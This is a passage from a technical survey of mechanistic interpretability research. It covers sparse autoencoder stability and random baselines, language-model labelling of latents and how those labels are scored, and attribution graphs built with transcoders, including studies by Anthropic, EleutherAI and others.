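Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that many unstable latents reflect an ambiguity rather than noise. If several features lie in the same plane, different SAEs can describe it with different sets of directions and reconstruct it equally well. The team built artificial 32-dimensional data with 80 ordinary features and 20 that shared a plane. SAEs found the 80 in nearly every run, but the latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the unstable latents of different SAEs occupied much the same region of activation space. That region may be a better candidate hypothesis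 than any single latent in it, although the team does not claim that the ambiguity explains every unstable latent.

Stability depends heavily on the type of SAE. The table shows results for the same GPT-2 layer and dictionary size.

| Type | Average active latents | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original penalty on activation size | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| Top-k | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |
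| Batch top-k | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.7% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3.4% |

The oldest design is the most stable but reconstructs worst. Longer training does not eliminate instability in top-k SAEs, since the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

Latents that are stable across seeds can still be wrong. Absorption follows from the training loss, so every seed could produce the same absorbed latents. But stability did help distinguish a trained GPT-2 from an untrained one. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although automatic labels could still score well.

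### Trained dictionaries against random ones

Korznikov and colleagues asked a different question about chance: how well would an SAE do if it had hardly learned its dictionary? They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with 73,728 latents each, and compared them with three null baselines:

- **Frozen decoder:** the directions stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder weights stay random, so the SAE learns only the directions and the threshold at which each latent fires.
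- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.

The evaluation used four standard measures: explained variance, how well a language model could predict from a label whether a latent fires, how well the single best latent detects a concept such as sentiment, and how cleanly the latents can be used to edit a fact. A clean edit would, for instance, change the country the model gives for Paris to Japan but leave the language spoken there as French.

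| Measure | Trained SAE | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Predictions from labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing facts | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results are less damaging than they look, because the soft-frozen SAE, which came closest overall, could still learn a great deal. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that value. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02.

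The fully frozen versions did clearly worse on two of the measures, explaining 58% and 60% of the variance and scoring around 0.6 on editing. But the version with a frozen decoder matched the trained SAE at detecting concepts in one setting, where both scored 0.70. Among more than 70,000 latents, one will probably track the concept by chance. This version also has a learned encoder that determines when each latent fires, so a latent can fire in a sensible pattern even if its direction is meaningless.

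Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than of SAEs. A good score on one of these measures is not enough to show that a dictionary contains the model's features. The dictionary would need to beat the baselines by a wide margin, and on some measures trained SAEs currently do so only against the strictest baselines.

### Practical tasks and the search for leads

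In 2025, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that SAEs often did not help with practical tasks, although they should if they find the model's real units. When the team tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, a *linear probe* (a single direction fitted to labelled examples) did better than classifiers built from SAE latents, particularly on unfamiliar kinds of prompts. The team then made basic research on SAEs a lower priority. Korznikov and colleagues cite several other studies from the same period in which SAEs generalised poorly or did worse than simpler methods. In a small preliminary comparison, Anthropic found that rewording the prompt changed Claude's political answers about as precisely as steering did.

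A probe has an advantage in such comparisons because someone has already decided what to look for and collected examples, which an SAE doesn't require. Barez and colleagues recommend supervised methods like probes when the concept is known in advance, and consider SAEs suited to exploration. Paulo and Belrose call a dictionary a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space, rather than a complete list of the features a model truly uses. On this view, the Supreme Court latent was worth finding even though the second SAE had no equivalent. Auditors can also search a dictionary for leads about a model's hidden behaviour and then check them in other ways.

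Other researchers hope to improve the dictionaries themselves. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from SAEs trained with many different seeds, kept those that reappeared most often, and briefly retrained the resulting SAE. It was more stable than an ordinary SAE and reconstructed activations almost as well, but the method requires training several SAEs first. Barez and colleagues describe a more radical approach from 2026, which fine-tunes the subject model together with its SAE while pushing the SAE's directions towards right angles with one another. Each activation then has only one decomposition. Because fine-tuning changes the subject model, the latents describe the new version and not necessarily the original.

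So far, SAEs with better scores have not reliably had more useful latents. Barez and colleagues note that JumpReLU SAEs have the best reported reconstruction for a given sparsity, but that such gains often do not improve results on downstream tasks. For MLP layers, many researchers now prefer transcoders to SAEs.

SAEs nevertheless remain a standard tool in late 2026. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, which includes SAEs for its Gemma 3 models, after publishing its negative results. Barez and colleagues advise users to report dead latents, duplicate latents and stability across seeds as well as reconstruction error. Before treating a latent as a unit of the model, they would also check whether removing it removes the concept from the model's responses, whether activating it alone produces the corresponding behaviour, and whether it affects anything else.

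## Language-model labels for sparse autoencoder features

A set of SAEs for one subject model can have millions of latents, all unlabeled. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source pipeline from EleutherAI that has a language model label each latent and then scores the labels. The pipeline follows the explain-and-score approach that Bills and colleagues used for GPT-2's neurons, but it gives the explainer different texts to read and replaces the simulation score with tests that need less compute.

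### From activations to a label

The main subject model was Gemma 2 9B, with SAEs of 16,000 or 131,000 latents per layer. The team also labelled latents from Llama 3.1 8B. The procedure for each latent is:

1. Run the subject model and the SAE on 10 million tokens of web text, and record where the latent fires.
2. Select 40 passages of 32 tokens in which it fires, drawn from the whole range of activation strengths.
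3. Give the passages to the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, with the firing tokens marked and their activations listed, and ask for a short description of the pattern.

All 40 passages activate the latent, so the explainer has no direct evidence of where the pattern stops. The choice of text also determines which latents can get a label. In the larger Gemma dictionaries, an average of 15% of latents per layer never fired on the 10 million tokens, compared with only 1% on a text collection closer to the SAEs' training data.

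Paulo and colleagues estimate that a million labels would cost $200. Checking them on 100 test passages per latent would cost about $5,900 with one of the two main scoring methods and $6,800 with the other.

A better explainer made little difference to label accuracy. Labels by Llama 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a person had median accuracies of 74–75% on a test where guessing gives 50%, and labels by the much smaller Llama 8B reached 70%. Since the person did about as well as the two larger models, the latents or the test may be limiting accuracy, rather than the explainer.

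### Five ways to score a label

Paulo and colleagues treat a label as a classifier, which should separate texts that activate the latent from texts that don't. Their standard test uses 100 texts of each kind, with the activating texts spread evenly over ten levels of activation strength. Four of their scores work this way:

- **Detection:** a language model reads the label and five texts, and decides which of the texts activate the latent.
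- **Fuzzing:** each text has some tokens marked, and a language model decides whether the marked tokens fit the label.
- **Surprisal:** a language model computes how much more probable a text x becomes when it follows the label z instead of a stock label z₀ ("Various unrelated sentences"). The difference, log p(x|z) − log p(x|z₀), should be larger for texts that activate the latent.
- **Embedding:** a small model turns the label and the texts into lists of numbers. Texts that activate the latent should be more similar to the label.

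The fifth, intervention scoring, changes the latent's activation and tests whether a label describes the effect on the output.

The team also had people rate how well 81 labels fitted particular texts. The table shows how closely each score's ranking of the labels matched the human raters' ranking, and the cost of each score.

| Score | Rank correlation with human ratings | Cost per 100,000 latents |
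|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 | $676 |
| Simulation | 0.60 | $3,600 to $18,700 |
| Detection | 0.59 | $588 |
| Surprisal | 0.34 | not reported |
| Embedding | 0.32 | $50 |

The scoring methods often rank labels differently. Across 800 labels, fuzzing had a rank correlation of 0.75 with simulation and 0.73 with detection, but the correlation was only 0.44 between simulation and detection, and 0.15 between simulation and surprisal. One latent fires on "is" in phrases like "This is needed because". Its label, about verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The label was good enough to recognise the right word once it was marked, but not to pick out the right texts. Another latent fires on parts of web addresses. Its label scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, because simulation requires guessing which part of the address will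 activate the latent.

### Sampling beyond the strongest activations

Bills and colleagues showed GPT-4 only the texts that activated a neuron most. Paulo and colleagues later compared this approach with two broader selections of texts on more than 500 latents. The table gives median scores.

| Passages given to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest activations only | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
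| Random sample of all activations | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Equal numbers from each level | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| None (label of a random latent) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Broader sampling raises the two main scores by only two to four points and lowers the third. The test texts also come from all levels of activation, which favours labels written from the same mixture.

On individual latents, either sampling method can do much better than the other, which the averages don't show. For one latent, the strongest activations led to a label about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. The broader sample added words like "buff" and "Buffy", and detection accuracy rose from 74% to 93%. For another latent, the strongest activations were clearly about food and leftovers, and the resulting label reached 89%. With the broader sample, the explainer missed the pattern and wrote a label about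 prepositions and articles, which reached 54%. Since scoring is automatic, a user could generate both labels and keep the better one, as long as they use fresh texts for the final score.

### A broad label with a high simulation score

The label "the word stop" is too broad for the unit described earlier, which fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) attributes to Bills and colleagues a similar case in which an overly broad label got a high simulation score.

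Suppose a unit activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", but its label is just "the word 'stop'". A simulator using this label predicts 10 for every "stop" and 0 for every other token. Its score is the correlation between its predictions and the real activations on ten texts of 64 tokens each. Five are top-activating texts, each with one "don't stop" on which the unit has an activation of 10, and the other five are random. The score is 1 if the random texts don't contain "stop", and 0.91 if one of them contains a single "stop" that doesn't follow either word. But if nine out of ten uses of "stop" in ordinary text don't follow "don't" or "won't", the label is wrong about 90% of the words it picks out, and the correlation over a large body of text would be only about 0.32.

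Detection would not reveal the problem either. If one random passage in 100 contains "stop", the label would produce one false alarm on average across the 100 inactive texts, and its accuracy would be 99.5%. Random texts cannot show whether a latent fires on a word in general or only in a certain context, because the word rarely appears in them, a weakness that Paulo and colleagues acknowledge.

Harder counterexamples would help, and EleutherAI suggests taking them from texts that activate a latent with a similar direction. It also had a language model write ten new texts to fit each of 300 labels for GPT-2 latents. For a significant fraction of the labels, the texts did not activate the latent, either because the label left out a necessary part of the context or because the language model wrote poor examples.

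### Labels for rare latents

Even a label without such an obvious flaw can be wrong about nearly every text it picks out, simply because most latents fire so rarely. Let p be the share of texts that activate the latent, r the share of those texts that the label correctly picks out, and f the share of inactive texts that it picks out by mistake. The label's precision, meaning the share of picked-out texts that really activate the latent, is

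r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p))

Suppose a label matches 90% of the texts that activate a latent and 10% of those that don't. On a test with equal numbers of each, its precision is 90%. But if the latent fires on only one text in 10,000, a million texts will include 100 that activate it, and the label will match 90 of them. It will also match 99,990 of the other 999,900. Of the 100,080 texts the label matches, fewer than one in 1,000 activate the latent.

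These numbers are realistic, since Paulo and colleagues put activating texts at less than 0.01% of the total for each latent. Their median label, with an accuracy of 74%, is less accurate than the one in this example. If that accuracy applied equally to activating and non-activating texts, only about one in 3,500 of the texts the label picked out would activate the latent.

A perfect score on a test with 100 inactive texts doesn't show that a label is precise. A label with a false-alarm rate of 3% has a 5% chance of making no mistakes on those texts. If the feature activates on about one text in 10,000, the label's precision would be 0.3% even if it picked out every activating text. For half of the picked-out texts to activate the feature, the false-alarm rate has to be about one in 10,000, and measuring a rate that low takes tens of thousands of inactive texts.

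The problem is much smaller for common latents. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) discusses latents that fire on more than 10%, or even 50%, of tokens. If a latent fires on 10% of texts, a label that is right 90% of the time has a precision of 50%.

How much this matters depends on how someone uses the label. Someone who looks up a latent that has just fired mostly needs the label to fit the text, which it does 90% of the time in the example, though a vague label would fit almost any text. A reader who instead uses the label "the word stop" to predict that the latent will fire whenever a text contains "stop" is relying on the label's precision, which the standard scores hardly test.

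### What activates a latent and what it does

A label based on activating texts gives little information about the latent's effect on the output. That effect depends on the latent's direction and on the later layers, and the language model that writes the label is shown neither.

EleutherAI gives an example from a small Pythia model. Given only the activating texts, the explainer described a latent as firing on "various function words and punctuation marks". When also given a list of tokens that the latent makes more likely, including "her", "she" and "herself", it revised its description to mention female pronouns.

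*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) tests two ways of labeling latents based on how they affect the model's output. VocabProj multiplies the latent's direction by the matrix the model uses to compute logits, and gives the explainer the 50 highest- and 50 lowest-scoring tokens. It takes almost no computation, but it ignores the layers between the latent and the output and works worse for latents in early layers. TokenChange fixes the latent at a high activation while the model runs on 32 random snippets, and lists the tokens whose logits change most.

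The team tested these labels and ordinary ones in two ways. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that fitted the label and five neutral ones. The label passed if the fitting sentences activated the latent more on average. In the output test, the team amplified the latent while the subject model wrote one set of text, and amplified a random latent for each of two other sets. A language model then had to pick the set that matched the label, with a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly.

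For residual-stream SAEs in Gemma 2 2B, about 57% of labels from Neuronpedia, a public database, passed the input test. For the other 43%, sentences written to fit the label activated the latent no more than neutral sentences did. The Neuronpedia labels passed the output test 49% of the time, compared with 56.5% for VocabProj and 55% for TokenChange. Giving the explainer both activating texts and output tokens raised the input-test pass rate to about 67%. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe the output test as fairly noisy, so not every failure means the label was wrong.

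They also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 latents, using only labels that had passed both tests. The two labels were similar for 41 latents and had no clear relation for 13. For 23, the output label was a more general version of the input label, and for another 23 the two described different parts of one role. For example, one latent fires on text about business and competition and promotes the word "war", as in "trade war" or "bidding war", so neither label alone would describe it well.

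Output labels can help activate latents that seem to be dead. The team took 1,850 latents that Neuronpedia listed as never firing and built prompts from their output labels and tokens. These prompts activated 62% of the latents in the residual stream and 9% of those in MLP layers. Most of the successful prompts consisted of a start-of-text marker and a single token, so it is unclear how often these latents would fire in ordinary text.

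Paulo and colleagues' *intervention score* measures how much easier it is to guess a label z after reading text that the model wrote with the latent amplified:

average of log p(z | text with the latent amplified) − average of log p(z | ordinary text)

A strong enough intervention could make the model repeat one word, which would be easy to describe. The team therefore compares latents at the same intervention strength, measured by the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the intervention.

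For this test, the explainer wrote new labels from the tokens that became more likely. In a late layer of Gemma 2 9B, these labels scored higher than both labels swapped between latents and labels for the latents of an SAE with random weights. The intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with the fuzzing scores of the ordinary labels. One latent in that layer makes the model produce words about reputation, but its ordinary label had a detection score of only 0.6. A low score on the standard tests is therefore weak evidence that a latent is meaningless, since the latent may have a clear effect but no simple trigger.

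### Labels for a transformer with random weights

A high score can also be misleading. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran EleutherAI's pipeline on transformers that had learned little or nothing. They trained SAEs on several versions of the Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters:

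- the normal trained model
- the model at the start of training
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size
- the same, but keeping the trained token embeddings
- a control, in which every token got a new random embedding each time it appeared

They then labelled 100 latents from each SAE and scored the labels with fuzzing. The control scored near chance, as expected. In the largest model, the scores for the random versions overlapped with those for the trained version. The SAEs also reconstructed the activations of the random models about as well as those of the trained model.

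This is possible because a random network still processes the same word similarly each time. If an activation is a sum of a few directions, multiplying it by a random matrix gives a sum of a few new directions, so the activations can keep the sparse structure of language. An SAE can then find a latent for a single word, which is easy to label. The random models had latents for "small", "tasks" and "papers", for example. In the control, a word has no consistent embedding, so there is no consistent pattern for an SAE to find.

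Heap and colleagues' data support this explanation. They measured how widely each latent's activation spread across different tokens. In the trained model, this spread increased in later layers, while latents in the random models mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Only the trained model had latents that fired on many different tokens and still got good labels.

The result therefore shows that a high average label score is not evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned. It doesn't show that SAEs find nothing in trained models, a reading Heap and colleagues explicitly reject. They tested only Pythia models, with one text collection and one explainer, but one clear case is enough to support the objection.

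Researchers in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, an online discussion of the paper, mostly accepted the result but attributed it to the scoring. One noted that single-token latents are the easiest to label, and another expected latents from random networks to look much worse on closer inspection. Both points are compatible with the paper. A more worrying reply was that SAEs may learn features of the data rather than of the model.

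Commenters also noted that Bricken and colleagues had already run this test in 2023, comparing a trained one-layer transformer with one that had random weights. Their label scores did separate the two. Heap and colleagues also found a gap between trained and random models at the smallest sizes they tested, but it narrowed as the models grew, so the earlier result is less reassuring about larger models.

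Paulo and colleagues used a different null baseline, an SAE with random weights on a trained model. Its labels had median scores of about 0.55, barely above the 0.51 for random labels. This is good evidence that the pipeline does not find patterns in arbitrary directions, but it does not rule out patterns that come from the text. In a similar test, Korznikov and colleagues kept the encoder weights random and trained only the SAE's directions and firing thresholds. About 30% of the labels still scored above 0.7.

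Individual labels from the trained Pythia model suggest another reason the averages are so close. One latent in the first layer fires on names like Kreber, Kregen and Kreikas. The explainer labeled it as words starting with "Re", often indicating repetition or return, and this label scored 0.96. In a late layer, every example shown for one latent mentions the company Procter & Gamble. Its label instead described fragments of words and scored 0.71. The simpler latent got the higher score even though its label was wrong about the meaning.

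Heap and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely compare label scores with those from a randomised model. Separating out single-token latents would also help. EleutherAI does this by inserting the tokens that most strongly activate a latent into strings of random words and checking whether it still activates. If it does, context has little effect on the latent, and a good label for it is weak evidence of what the model has learned.

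## Attribution graphs, which propose mechanisms for single prompts

The components that circuit search connects are hard to interpret. SAE latents are easier to interpret, but an SAE does not identify connections between them. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) combined the two methods by searching for circuits made of latents.

They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream in every layer of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. SAEs never reconstruct activations perfectly, so they gave each one an *error node* that holds whatever its latents miss. The latents and the error then add up to the real activation, so the model's output stays the same. They scored the nodes with the same kind of gradient-based estimate as edge attribution patching.

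On subject-verb agreement, circuits made of latents needed fewer than 100 nodes to explain most of the model's performance, while circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 to explain half of it. This comparison overstates the latents' advantage, because a single error node can carry a lot of unexplained computation. Marks and colleagues set a stricter threshold to get a circuit small enough to read, which left 86 nodes. These give a sensible account of how the model picks a verb after "The athlete that the managers like". Some latents detect whether the subject is singular, others detect the clause that follows it, and later ones promote the matching verb form. But the circuit's faithfulness was only 0.21, so it leaves most of the behaviour unexplained.

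The latents were still useful. The team trained a classifier to recognise professions from data in which gender perfectly predicted the profession. After a person removed the latents that looked irrelevant to profession, the classifier's accuracy on balanced data rose from 61.9% to 88.5%.

### A substitute for the MLP layers

SAE latents are hard to connect across an MLP layer. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), point out that a latent typically combines a huge number of neurons, each with its own nonlinear function. They instead used *transcoders*, which are built like SAEs but learn to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. A transcoder can therefore replace the layer in the model, with a few active latents in place of thousands of neurons.

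Anthropic's version, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe, uses *cross-layer transcoders*. Each latent reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the latents there have the activations

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

and the predicted MLP output is

ŷ_ℓ = D_{1→ℓ} a_1 + D_{2→ℓ} a_2 + … + D_{ℓ→ℓ} a_ℓ

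where E and D are learned matrices, and JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. The team trained these transcoders for an 18-layer research model, with up to 10 million latents, and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024, with up to 30 million.

With transcoders in place of every MLP layer, the largest substitute for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard, since it used only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. To study a particular prompt, the team builds a closer substitute, the *local replacement model*:

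1. Run the original model on the prompt and store its activations.
2. Replace the MLP layers with transcoders, and add the difference between the real and the predicted output back in as a fixed error term.
3. Freeze the attention weights and the rescaling factors at their values from the original run.

The error terms guarantee that the output now exactly matches the original model's, so the match is not evidence that the two models compute the answer in the same way.

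### Computing and pruning the graph

An *attribution graph* shows how this substitute computes one token. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents at each position, the error terms and the most likely next tokens. With attention frozen, the only nonlinear step left is each latent's threshold, so the input to a latent is a plain sum over earlier nodes. The edge from latent s to latent t is

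edge = a_s · w_st

where a_s is the activation of s, and w_st is the weight of all direct paths from s to t. One backward pass from t gives all its incoming edges. Edge attribution patching only approximates the effect of a patch, but these edges are exact within the substitute.

Suppose a "Texas" latent receives 2.0 from a "Dallas" latent (an activation of 4 times a weight of 0.5), 0.6 from a "state" latent and 0.4 from an error node. Its total input is 3.0. Setting the "Dallas" latent to zero should reduce that input to 1.0.

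Even short prompts can produce millions of edges, so an algorithm prunes the graph. It takes the absolute values of the edges into each node and scales them to sum to 1. If A is the matrix of scaled edges, the total influence of each node on each other node, over paths of any length, is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

In the example, "Dallas" supplies two thirds of the input to "Texas". If "Texas" supplies 30% of the input to the "Austin" logit, and "Dallas" has no other route to it, then "Dallas" has an influence of 0.2 on "Austin". By default, the algorithm keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then prunes the edges in a similar way. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. Since the algorithm uses absolute values, a node can rank highly by suppressing the answer.

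### What people still decide

Training the transcoder, computing the graph and pruning it are automatic. A researcher chooses the prompt, labels each latent after reading the texts that activate it, and groups latents with similar roles into *supernodes*. The researcher then decides which paths to show and how to interpret them. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that the overall picture is usually clear within one to two hours.

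How latents should be grouped depends on the prompt. In one graph for an acronym, three latents responded to "digital" in different contexts, but all that mattered was that the word starts with D. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic clustering and found no method that produced all the groups they needed. They found their own labels more reliable than automatic ones, but still made mistakes. In a study of addition, they labeled a latent as representing sums ending in 5, when it actually represented a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. They noticed only because they could check every pair of two-digit numbers.

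The finished diagrams leave out parts the researchers consider boring, such as latents that only indicate that a prompt is about maths. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the behaviour the remaining parts explain.

### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might work out the state first or have memorised a link between the two cities. Lindsey and colleagues computed the attribution graph for this prompt and grouped its latents under labels such as "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

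One path runs from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "say Austin", and another from "capital" to "say a capital" to "say Austin". The graph also contains direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the proposed mechanism combines two-step reasoning with a shortcut.

The team then intervened on the real model, having fixed the groups and labels beforehand.

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Inhibit "Dallas" | "Texas" and "say Austin" weaken, "say a capital" barely changes, and the model names other state capitals |
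| Inhibit "capital" | "Say a capital" and "say Austin" weaken, and "Texas" barely changes |
| Inhibit "say a capital" | The model gives an answer that is not a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

For the last test, the team took the "California" latents from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". This result is the most convincing because the proposed mechanism predicted a specific new answer.

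Some of the other effects are less informative than they look, because the experiments keep attention frozen, which almost guarantees that an intervention on "Dallas" has the predicted direct effect on "Texas". Only the effects on the later links and the final answer really test the proposed mechanism. The team also used strong interventions, setting latents to a negative multiple of their usual activation instead of zero. The results therefore show that the route through "Texas" can control the answer, but not how much the answer normally depends on that route compared with the shortcut.

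This process produces a labelled causal graph for one prompt in a substitute model. The graph represents the real model's mechanism only indirectly, and Lindsey and colleagues describe their graphs as hypotheses. It also doesn't automatically generalise to other prompts. In a 2025 overview by researchers from five organisations, Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen call such graphs "execution traces", which can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds any two numbers.

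### How closely the substitute matches

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published case studies from these successes. A satisfying explanation can still be wrong, so this figure is not an accuracy rate.

Ameisen and colleagues compared the substitutes with the real models more directly.

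| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction error, 18-layer model | 11.5% |
| Reconstruction error, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21.7% |
| Rank correlation between one latent's influence on another in the graph and the effect of ablating it | 0.72 |
| Similarity of a disturbance's effects in the substitute and the original, one layer later (1 = same direction) | about 0.6 to 0.8 |

With a correlation of 0.72, averaged over 20 prompts, the graph is a good guide to which latents affect each other. But the last measure gets significantly worse over further layers because small discrepancies compound, so claims about single links are safer than claims about long chains. The case studies also come from Haiku, where the reconstruction error is nearly twice as high as in the 18-layer model.

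*DifFRACT* (2026) ran a similar test on graphs for an image generator by ablating latents in the original model, and found comparable fidelity. It tested only graphs from its own case studies.

Cross-layer transcoders can also misrepresent the steps in a model's computation. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", graphs from ordinary per-layer transcoders contain a path of seven "Copenhagen" latents, each activating the next. The cross-layer version merges them into latents in the first layer. This makes the graph much easier to read but hides a loop in which "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" latents strengthen each other. If the model uses that loop, the simpler graph is wrong about the mechanism.

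### Attention, errors and inactive latents

Because attention is frozen, a graph can show what information moved between positions, but not why. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that attention heads found the name because it had followed "Aunt" before. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph similarly traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list, without showing how the model determined that 1945 was correct.

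Error nodes can hide the computation too. Haiku refused a prompt that requested malware in words with scrambled spelling. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace what had triggered the refusal. Even in graphs that work well, some influence passes through error nodes. In one example, 61% of the influence from the prompt to the output passed through latents rather than error nodes, compared with 37% when the team used per-layer transcoders.

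A graph also shows only active latents, but a model's answer may depend on a latent that stayed inactive. Haiku has "can't answer" latents that are on by default, and familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher must know that these latents would otherwise have been active. The team found these latents by comparing his name with an invented one, Michael Batkin.

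The choice of latents can obscure the model's representations. The 2025 overview cites evidence that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. Attribution graphs for the same task show something more like lookup tables, with separate latents for different combinations of digits. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen give this as an example of how transcoders can "shatter" a geometric structure, because training rewards them for preserving information but not geometry.

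### Public tools

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for making these graphs, two months after the original papers. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes the library, which computes and prunes the graph from a single prompt, displays it for users to label and group, and runs interventions. It supports models with up to 14 billion parameters. People had made more than 7,000 graphs on the Neuronpedia website by the time of the 2025 overview, which reports that several groups had reproduced many of the original findings on small models.

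Computing a graph is quick. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports times from a few seconds for the smallest Qwen-3 model to a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter version. Training the transcoders takes most of the compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on one high-end GPU for Gemma 2 2B and 3,844 hours for the 9B version.

Transcoders that imitate the model's output more closely do not necessarily produce better graphs. In one experiment in the overview, researchers fine-tuned GPT-2's transcoders to match the model's predictions. The KL divergence fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the share of influence passing through latents fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

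Researchers often still interpret attribution graphs by hand. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), for example, extended the method to a model that processes images but relied on human experts to derive the final circuit.

### Grouping and labelling by machine

In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated nearly all of the interpretation. Their graphs use the model's neurons as nodes, so they need no transcoder and have no reconstruction error. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found that circuits of neurons performed about as well as circuits of SAE latents, so using neurons may lose little performance. However, Ameisen and colleagues got clearly better results with transcoders than with neurons.

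For each neuron, ADAG measures which input tokens drive it and which output tokens it promotes. It then clusters neurons that are similar in both respects, and language models label the clusters. People choose only the number of clusters. On the Dallas question, Llama 3.1 8B gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Ablating a cluster labelled "Dallas Texas" reduced this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%, which fits the label.

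The team also studied a prompt that sometimes gets Llama to recommend taking five leftover pills at once. The unmodified model gave harmful advice in 28% of its responses. The table shows how often Llama did so when the team changed one cluster.

| Automatic label | Cluster set to zero | Cluster doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
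| Urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

All five clusters affect the behaviour, but their labels are a poor guide to how. Removing "medication safety deflection" eliminated harmful advice and removing "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled its rate, the opposite of what their labels suggest. Arora and colleagues concluded that the "urgent medication reminders" cluster probably handles instruction-following in general.

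*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) presents a simpler approach. GPT-5 mini describes each latent from five texts and the tokens that the latent promotes or suppresses, then sorts the descriptions into groups. It does not use the graph's edges. This costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for a larger one.

Another test used 15 graphs that people had already annotated. Given a description of a group, a language model had to pick which one of ten latents belonged to it. It succeeded 81% of the time for automatic groups of similar size to the human ones, 67% for the human groups and 22% for random groups. GPT-5 mini formed the automatic groups from latents with similar descriptions, and the test favors such groups, so the higher score doesn't show that they better reflect the computation.

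The pipeline also found a group for the intermediate step, such as "Texas", in 97 of 100 questions about capitals. Suppressing these groups made the right answer less likely. However, GPT-5 mini is given the question and can easily infer the intermediate step from it. Only one of the 100 graphs lacked any latents for that step, so the test gives almost no evidence about how often the pipeline would report a step that isn't there. On arithmetic, the pipeline's labels were too coarse to capture the known structure.

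Patel and colleagues then annotated graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia and had another language model select the ten most interesting. They judged two worth reporting. In one, Gemma 2 2B continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and latents for rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water. The full continuation was "Fork of the Flathead River", which suggests that the model was planning to mention a river, but the team presents this as a proof-of-concept result that needs further investigation.

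### Swapping one answer for another

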